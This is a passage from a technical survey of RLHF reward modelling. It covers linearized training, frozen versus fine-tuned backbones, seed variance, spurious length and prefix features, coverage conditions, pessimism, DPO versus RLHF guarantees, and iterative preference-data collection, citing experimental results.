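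Malladi and colleagues also prove that very wide networks train almost linearly under a condition that ordinary reward models don't meet. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output must vanish on every example before fine-tuning begins, which means that a wide enough pretrained model must already solve the task. They note that a randomly initialized head can't meet this condition. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a new head that gives both responses about the same score starts with a derivative of about −0.5 on every comparison, however wide the network is. A reward model that names the better answer in words could avoid this problem by keeping its pretrained output layer. But if people split 73 to 27 on a pair, the derivative can't vanish for both labels. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so reward models could still train almost linearly for some other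 reason.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can push training towards the linear regime. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearized version was 0.54 with no penalty and 0.32 with the strongest one, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. A divergence of 0.32 is still large for a task with two classes. If it is in nats, it is about the divergence of a coin that lands heads 88% of the time from a fair coin. Their upper bound on the gap between the two models also keeps growing with training time, even under a strong penalty.

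Other results are more consistent with the linear view. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in pretrained transformer decoders if they are wide enough. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a real language model changes during fine-tuning but its direction remains stable. If the kernel changes only in scale, training follows the same path at a different speed, and the features can still be treated as fixed. Nobody seems to have measured whether the kernel of a reward model with a new head behaves this way.

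### Frozen and trained backbones compared

The more direct test is to freeze the backbone and measure how much accuracy drops. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this with Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from it and on two other preference benchmarks, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

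| Comparisons | Reward model | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained backbone | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Trained backbone with text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained backbone | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Trained backbone with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

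The frozen model did worse throughout the table, although its nonlinear head could express more than the theory's linear one. Training it on ten times as many comparisons did not improve its accuracy on held-out pairs. The estimation bound for a linear head would shrink by a factor of 3.2 over the same range, so sampling error probably did not limit the frozen model's accuracy. More likely, the head could not recover what people preferred from the pretrained features, which is misspecification. With only 8,000 comparisons, however, the frozen model did better on HHH-Alignment and tied on MT-Bench.

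Results from the models with a text loss suggest that training should change the features, but only within limits. Yang, Ding and colleagues kept the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head and continued training it to write the preferred answers, so the hidden vectors had to stay useful for generating text. At 40,000 comparisons, this added 2.7 points on held-out pairs and 8.4 on HHH-Alignment. They argue that a randomly initialized head distorts the pretrained features early in training, and that this hurts mostly on unfamiliar data.

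Freezing only part of the network gives mixed results. *GRAM* (2025) reports a gain of 2.6 points on RewardBench for an 8-billion-parameter model but no similar gain for a 3-billion-parameter model. It also reports that partial freezing risks lowering accuracy on data like the training set.

### Same comparisons, different seeds

If the comparisons determined the reward, retraining with a different random seed would change little. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons of summaries and assistant answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 0.8 points.

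But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every size. Some of this disagreement is harmless because several of the 16 may be about equally good, but near-ties don't account for all of it. Models with a different pretraining seed from the model that picked the response gave it a significantly lower score than models that shared that seed, even at the largest size. Agreement fell further once reinforcement learning had moved the policy away from its starting point.

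*The MultiBERTs* (2021) had earlier found the same pattern in BERT, a language model used for classification. Classifiers from different seeds agreed on more than 90% of ordinary test examples in nearly every task, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading examples varied by almost 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Reward models can disagree even when they start from the same pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained in the same way from Gemma-2B-it. Their scores for RewardBench responses varied substantially, and so did the gaps between accepted and rejected responses, so the models differed by more than an additive constant. If the backbone had been frozen and the loss convex, runs trained to convergence on the same data would have agreed. The variation could come from features that changed during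 training, from stopping before convergence, or from both.

Freezing the backbone would not remove disagreement between pretraining seeds, because each pretrained model supplies its own $\phi$. More comparisons would bring the two reward models closer together if the true reward were linear in both sets of features and the data covered the responses in question. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an uncertainty set calculated from the data accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for the choice of representation. The theorem's error term also leaves out the choice of representation.

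### Length, tone and other inherited features

Some errors don't vary with the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which every reward model in an ensemble gave a good score to a verbose reply that failed to answer the question. A pretrained backbone represents length and tone because they help predict text, and the reward head can use these features whether or not people care about them.

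Freezing the backbone can make this worse. Suppose that, for the earlier pairs in which the correct answer is always longer, the frozen features encode length on three times the scale of correctness. A small penalty on $\theta$ selects the smallest weights that fit. Each feature's share grows with the square of its scale, so length gets 1.8 of the 2 points and correctness gets 0.2. Every run then reaches the same reward, which gives a long wrong answer a higher score than a short correct one.

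Two 2026 papers propose ways to control which learned features affect the reward. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the hidden vector into two parts and compute the reward from only one. A bottleneck limits how much information that part can carry, and adversarial training removes from the other part any information that predicts preferences. To test the method, they added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30% of each had the prefix. A standard reward model scored 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, while the factored model scored 70.6%, 1.7 points lower.

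Maximum likelihood explains the standard model's behavior. When only one answer in a training pair had the prefix, it was the preferred one 16 times out of 17, so the best-fitting reward gives the prefix a bonus of $\log 16$, or about 2.8 points. In the test set, 42% of pairs had the prefix on only one answer. A model that always chose the prefixed answer in those pairs and kept its usual accuracy on the rest would have scored about 62%, slightly more than the standard model did. The labels don't mark the prefix as irrelevant, so the factored model's protection must come from its constraints, and it isn't obvious why they should single out this cue. The experiment also can't separate inherited features from learned ones, because the researchers had planted the prefix in the starting model's training data too.

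In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from non-negative factors, with a prior that keeps most of them near zero. They tested it on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the rejected answers are longer and better formatted. With Gemma-2B-it and 40,000 comparisons, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy improved much less, so length was only part of the problem. The standard model got 33.6% of the hard pairs right, and the published averages imply about 36% for the new one, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

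On ordinary benchmarks, the same method helped a weak model more than a strong one. It raised Gemma-2B-it's accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 83.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, already at 93.1% on RewardBench, gained half a point. Both papers' methods train the backbone instead of returning to fixed features, and restrict what the head can use from it.

### Where the linear theory fits

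The theory fits best when a developer trains a small head on strong, frozen embeddings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates a reward model during reinforcement learning by retraining only its head, partly because retraining the whole network would take too much compute. The features are then fixed before the new data arrive, and $d$ is the number of inputs to the head. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtains strong reward models from a linear head on frozen vision-language features. However, it finds that models with similar benchmark scores can have different specializations, and that higher accuracy does not always lead to better best-of-N choices.

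Freezing the backbone also compares best with training it when comparisons are scarce, which is when the bound is loosest. With 8,000 comparisons and 2,048 features, the width of the last hidden layer in Llama-3.2-1B, the square root in the bound is about 0.5, and the constants make the bound larger still. Hundreds of thousands of comparisons would tighten the bound, but with that much data developers have good reason to train the backbone. The resulting model's scores on unfamiliar responses depend on its pretraining and random seed as well as on the comparisons, and the bound has no term for pretraining or the seed.

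## Data that cover the responses the policy will produce

The estimation bound limits a reward model's error only on pairs like those that annotators compared. A trained policy may produce quite different responses, which the reward model may score inaccurately. Theorists therefore assume coverage, meaning that the policy of interest produces no response vastly more often than the source of the data did.

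### Three definitions

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. Global coverage then requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that every possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every possible policy" includes one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one over the probability of that response. Local coverage asks for the same thing only near the reference policy:

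$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

Single-policy coverage concerns only the best policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C^*$$

If a different model wrote the responses, the denominator should contain that model's probabilities instead, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out.

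Global coverage is unachievable in practice for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-2500}$. Even small changes to token probabilities compound over a response. If a policy gives each token of a 500-token response 1.1 times the probability that the reference policy gave it, for instance 55% instead of 50%, the ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$.

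Single-policy coverage is much easier to satisfy, but it can still fail badly. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reweights responses by $\exp(r^*/\beta)$, so $C^*$ is at most $\exp(\text{reward range}/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000 if rewards span 1 point and $5\times10^{21}$ if they span 5. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites proofs that, in the worst case, a learner starting from the reference policy needs roughly $C^*$ samples to find a reward-maximizing policy.

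Probability ratios ignore what a reward model can infer about one response from another. In the linear theory, Zhu and colleagues therefore measure coverage in feature space:

$$\Big\|\,(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

Here $\pi^*(x)$ is the best response to prompt $x$, $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible, and $v$ is a baseline feature vector. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. The norm is small if the compared pairs often differed along the direction from the baseline to the best responses. If the features are fixed and the true reward is linear in them, the data can therefore cover a response well even if nobody compared it.

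### Pessimism and the failure of plain maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four responses in which learning accurately on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. The greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, has an expected loss of at least 0.1 relative to the best response for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. A pessimistic policy trained on the same data has a loss of at most $C\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability $1-\delta$, and this bound approaches zero as $n$ grows.

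A simpler example shows the same flaw. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Annotators compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the data contain one win and no losses for C, so maximum likelihood raises C's reward as far as the model class allows. If the class allows a gap of 5, the learned reward places C 5 above B and A only about 1 above B, so the greedy policy always answers C. Averaged over both outcomes of the single comparison, the policy's expected loss is about 0.54 ($0.27 \times 2$), and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

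The pessimistic policy considers every weight vector that is reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the lowest reward that any of those vectors would give it. In the linear model this amounts to a deduction from the fitted reward:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \big\langle \hat\theta,\ \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\big\rangle \;-\; f\,\Big\|(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

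The factor $f$ is the estimation bound, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 comparisons in the example and B as the baseline, the norm is about 1 for A and 100 for C, so C's deduction is 100 times A's. Adding more comparisons of A with B shrinks A's deduction toward zero but leaves C's about the same. The policy then picks A even when C won its only comparison.

The resulting loss is at most $f$, up to a constant, times the coverage norm of the best policy. It doesn't matter how poorly the data cover bad responses, since pessimism only makes the policy avoid them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same contrast with an average version of coverage. For a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt, it defines

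$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Its bound for the pessimistic policy depends on $C(\pi^*)$, while its bound for the greedy policy depends on the worst response that any reward function in the class could rank first.

Developers don't train the greedy policy of this theorem, because they use a KL penalty that discourages responses the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose the reference policy gives C 0.1% of the time and divides the rest evenly between A and B, and the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the best KL-penalized policy answers C 7% of the time. C becomes more likely than A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.64, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy answers C almost always, like the greedy policy. The theorem does not apply to KL-penalized training, but the same mistake occurs when $\beta$ is small relative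 to the error in the reward.

Zhu and colleagues see the regularization in InstructGPT's training as a practical substitute for pessimism. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference policy and still give some responses exponentially more often. When the comparisons come from other models, as they did for Rufus-Air, the penalty also measures distance from the wrong distribution. A response can then be common under the reference policy but absent from the comparisons, so its score may be badly wrong and the KL penalty does nothing to discourage it.

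### What DPO needs and what RLHF needs

Song and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF that trains the policy on its own samples. They assume both methods have a mean squared reward error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy, and examine what each can then guarantee about $J$, the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO could learn a policy that multiplies the best policy's probabilities for the first two responses by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ and gives the remainder to the third. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward error $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of 0.01, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. The implicit rewards of the first two are each off by only 0.01, and the gap between them is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at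 its minimum. The loss would stay there even if the third response got 99%. But because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the KL-regularized objective $J$ is $-\infty$.

The KL divergence is infinite only because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, whereas language models give every text some probability. If the reference policy gave that response a probability of $10^{-20}$, it would add about 4 nats to the KL divergence and so subtract 0.4 from $J$, apart from any harm the response itself does. However, DPO never samples from its own policy, so its loss still doesn't measure how much probability has moved to responses outside the data. The proof shows that some policies that minimize the loss put probability on such responses, but it doesn't show how often gradient training finds one.

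RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalizing them. The trained policy must do at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. It can gain at most $2R'$ in reward by moving, so its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. It therefore stays inside a KL ball, where local coverage is enough. The two guarantees are

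$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Song and colleagues warn that the local constant can still be exponentially large. Within a ball of radius $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$, the probability ratio for a response can reach about $\exp(\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/\pi(y\mid x))$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the radius is 20 nats, so the ratio could reach $e^{200}$ for a response that the policy gives 10% of the time. The exact RLHF solution's ratios never exceed $e^{2R'/\beta}$, here about $5\times10^8$, but even with that smaller constant, the reward error would have to be below about $2\times10^{-9}$ for the bound to fall below 1. The theorem is a good reason to expect RLHF to be safer than DPO outside the data, but for realistic values it guarantees almost nothing about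 either method.

They tested the explanation with a method called HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. If missing control over the KL divergence is part of DPO's problem, this should help without any new preference labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, it did:

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference policy |
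|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had reached in earlier work. (The next section but three compares online with offline training more broadly.)

If the divergences in the table are in nats, a typical summary from the smaller DPO model, at most 53 tokens long, was $e^{44.9}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. The corresponding figure for HyPO is about $6\times10^{11}$. Policies this far from the reference policy still wrote usable summaries, which suggests that a coverage condition requiring small probability ratios is much stricter than good performance needs.

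DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, probably because it generalizes between responses. Suppose three responses have a single feature $\phi$ with values 1, 2 and 3, the true reward equals the feature, and the data compare only the first two. The policy is proportional to $\exp(\theta\phi)$ and starts out uniform. With $\beta = 1$, DPO moves it to 9%, 24% and 67%. The response that annotators preferred becomes less likely than it was at the start, and the one they never saw becomes the most likely. This matches the best policy, but DPO would produce the same policy from the same data if the third response were bad. Song and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to explain why both probabilities often fall. They conclude that it can be desirable when the features connect seen and unseen responses properly, and harmful when they don't.

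### Coverage that nobody can compute

The theorems state their guarantees in terms of a coverage constant that they treat as known, but most of the algorithms don't need its value. Pessimistic estimation takes the matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ and the width $f$ of the confidence set as inputs, while the coverage of the best policy appears only in the guarantee. DPO and PPO don't use the constant either, so a developer can run them without learning whether the guarantee is meaningful.

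Some choices depend on coverage. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), best-of-N sampling needs $N$ of order $C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, to return an optimal response with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The constant $C_{\text{base}}$ is large when the base model rarely gives an optimal response. If it gives one only once in 1,000 tries, 100 samples will include one about 10% of the time. Song and colleagues derive a version of DPO that keeps the policy within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty whose weight the developer tunes.

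Nobody can compute the constant for a language model. The maximum runs over every possible text, and the best policy depends on the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal. The denominator is also unknown when the responses come from people or from models whose probabilities are unavailable. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, note that even a less strict, averaged measure of coverage can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the data. They make an exception for distillation, where a teacher model wrote the data and its probabilities are available.

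Sampling helps with averages but can miss rare responses that matter. For example, a policy's KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference policy may come entirely from 1% of its responses, each about $e^{100}$ times likelier than under the reference policy. A hundred samples from the policy would include none of those responses 37% of the time.

Feature-space coverage looks more practical. For a frozen backbone with 4,096 features, $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is just a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. But a reward model's features usually change during training, and Zhu and colleagues say that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks. Song and colleagues similarly consider an earlier method with explicit pessimism computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

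Developers can measure several quantities related to coverage, but none can replace the coverage constant in the theorems. They can use the policy's own samples to estimate the KL divergence, and choose $\beta$ by trying several values. For tasks with checkable answers, they can measure pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is correct. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model by a tournament. Each version is compared with every other by counting the held-out responses to which it gives less than $1/N$ of the other's probability, and the version whose highest count is lowest wins.

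### A test of a bound that depends on coverage and curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study DPO and its relatives as ordinary loss minimization. They use a more forgiving definition of coverage. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the error in the policy's log-probability for a response, after subtracting the average error over the responses in the data. Coverage then requires

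$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\mathcal D}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]$$

A bounded probability ratio is enough to satisfy the condition, but the condition can also hold when the ratio is enormous, provided that errors on the data reflect errors elsewhere. The theorem bounds the KL divergence between the best policy and the trained one. If the trained policy's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, part of the bound is of order $\sqrt{C\epsilon/c}$, where $c$ is the curvature of the loss around the best policy. When the loss is nearly flat there, a policy can be far from the best one and still have almost the same loss, so the data constrain it weakly.

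DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, whereas the squared loss used in a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), has the same curvature everywhere. The theorem therefore implies that squared loss should be more reliable, although Agarwal and colleagues concede that the model of human choice behind it is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

In one experiment, a 770-million-parameter T5 model was trained on TL;DR with either logistic or squared loss, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared its summaries with those of the starting policy. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with squared loss it stayed stable. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply under logistic loss and much less under squared loss.

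By the end of training, the average gap in log-ratios under DPO was 73, which is an implicit reward gap of 7.3 with $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to 99.9% agreement among annotators. The curvature $c$ there was 0.00066, compared with 2.0 for squared loss, so with the same $C$ and $\epsilon$ the term $\sqrt{C\epsilon/c}$ would be about 55 times as large for DPO.

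This is good evidence that the shape of the loss matters, but it hardly tests the role of coverage. All the variants used the same data, and nobody measured or varied $C$. The curvature figures come from the end of training, after the logistic policies had collapsed, so low curvature may have caused the collapse, or the growing gaps may have caused both. An experiment that held the loss fixed and changed which responses annotators compared would test the role of coverage better.

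### Good responses within the base model's reach

So far coverage has concerned the comparisons and what they reveal about the reward. Training on the policy's own samples also requires the starting model to produce good responses now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

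The target $\pi$ is a policy that gives good responses, and $\hat\pi$ is the model that will generate the samples. The profile is the share of the target's responses that the model gives at most $1/N$ times as often as the target does, so lower is better. A few responses that the model would almost never give raise the profile only slightly, but they can make the maximum ratio of target to model probability very large.

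A good profile is sufficient for best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and 1, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M \le 1/2$ and the developer draws at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, the expected reward falls short of the target's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that takes 922 samples. Conversely, there is always some reward function for which best-of-N falls short by at least $\tfrac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. One such function gives a reward of 1 to the responses that the model produces at most $1/(2N)$ times as often as the target, and 0 to all others. The chance that $N$ draws include a rewarded response is then at most half the chance that the target produces one.

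Coverage is therefore necessary only in the worst case over reward functions. A model that misses the target's good answers may still do well if it has other good answers. The necessity result also applies only to best-of-N. Chen and colleagues call coverage "necessary and sufficient for post-training" in their abstract, but say in their discussion that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

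Their main theorem explains how pretraining could provide coverage even when cross-entropy, its usual measure of success, looks poor. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the training text. Over whole sequences, it exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which can grow in proportion to sequence length. A general inequality gives $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, so when KL grows this way, keeping the bound small requires $N$ to grow exponentially with length.

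Maximum likelihood does better than that inequality suggests. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.1% and the training set has 500 examples. The response is missing from the data 61% of the time, and maximum likelihood then gives it zero probability. This makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the model fails to cover only 0.1% of the distribution. The theorem extends this idea to general model classes that contain the data distribution. Its bound on the coverage profile has two terms that shrink as data accumulate, and neither depends explicitly on sequence length or on the largest probability ratio. One of them also shrinks as $1/\log N$. In this sense, coverage "generalizes faster" than cross-entropy. However, the theorem assumes an exact maximizer, and coverage can provably depend on sequence length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

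The experiments trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. In one, 90% of the fine-tuning graphs required one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% required the opposite rule, and the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of graph. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved and then worsened as the model assigned less probability to the paths required by the minority rule. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

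A model can have lower cross-entropy than another but be less likely to produce a correct response in eight samples. A model that follows the majority rule 90% of the time minimizes cross-entropy. A single sample from it is right 82% of the time, and at least one of eight samples is right 95.7% of the time. For a model that follows each rule half the time, these figures are 50% and 99.6%.

In the other experiment, which trained on paths through 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, KL divergence grew in proportion to path length but coverage did not. Both tasks were designed to show this effect. The second, for example, included a small share of graphs that the model couldn't learn from the available data, which raised the KL divergence but barely affected coverage.

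*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on the language model OLMo-3 7B. During supervised fine-tuning, the method skips the examples whose loss has already fallen most, so that training concentrates on responses to which the model still assigns low probability. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, while pass@1 changed little on average. After the same reinforcement learning was applied to both kinds of checkpoint, those from the filtered fine-tuning had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the three coding comparisons, they had started with lower pass@1, so choosing the checkpoint with the higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning would have meant choosing the worse starting point each time.

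Whether coverage is necessary depends on how much information the reward provides. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation and rewarded only complete matches. Training raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, learned nothing. When the reward instead rose with similarity to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

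The contrast was sharper on a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 4% of the time at first, 10% after training with a reward for the right answer, and 92% after training with credit for intermediate steps. A version trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, though it earned more of that credit during training. Coverage alone doesn't explain these results, since a starting rate of about 4% was enough for the quotation but not for the mathematics problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the worst case for rewards based only on the outcome, in which any algorithm may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

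These experiments used checkable rewards. A reward model trained on preferences gives every response a graded score, which is closer to partial credit, so preference training may depend less on the base model already producing excellent answers. But partial credit helped in the mathematics experiment because it was accurate at each step. A learned reward can guide the policy to responses that the base model rarely gives, but only if it also scores the unfamiliar responses along the way correctly. A fixed set of comparisons may not include any responses like these. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes is a remedy, but it violates the assumption that all the data existed before training began.

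## Preference data collected in a single round

The standard theorems assume that preference data is collected once. The developer draws $n$ comparisons from a fixed distribution, and annotators label them all before training begins, so the trained policy has no influence on which responses annotators see. In practice, many developers then ask annotators to label responses from the model they have just trained.

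Within a single round, PPO and GRPO train on new responses that the policy generates at every step, but an existing reward model scores them, and its scores add no new information about what people want. If the reward model overrates flattery, it will keep giving flattering responses high scores no matter how many the policy generates, and only new preference labels can correct the error.

*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) compares updating the reward model after each round with keeping the first one throughout. The system suggests queries to users of a search assistant, and its reward model predicts users' clicks. On one task, the click-through measure rose from 63.05 to 70.50 with the updates but reached only 64.08 without them.

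### How developers collect data in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of collecting preference data in repeated rounds at Anthropic. The team found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. Roughly every week, it had crowdworkers compare responses from its best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, the team deployed several saved versions at once.

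Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses mostly from early models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among three kinds of responses: those used for the first policy, those an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and those from the later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model got 74% of held-out pairs right in the oldest data and 67% in the newest.

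Meta also collected new comparisons in rounds, using recent versions of Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and April 2025. For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations, paid annotators to compare responses, retrained the reward models, and trained Llama 3.1 70B again on the updated data. They also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, so the team used them only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. In week-long tests on randomly assigned users, seven of the eight versions released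 after the public launch increased engagement.

Other teams, such as Chang and colleagues with Rufus-Air, collect no new labels. Their prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work that was built over several rounds with different models. A developer who downloads it as one batch therefore does not have samples from a single policy.

The prompts can change between rounds too. In a chat product, a prompt is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts raised their measures of engagement depth and breadth by 10.6% and 1.6%, respectively. The theory does not account for this effect because it assumes that the prompt distribution does not depend on the policy.

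### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Nie and colleagues also tested each reward model on batches of comparisons collected after its training. The table gives the accuracy for comparisons of responses to existing conversations.

| Last batch used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
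| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

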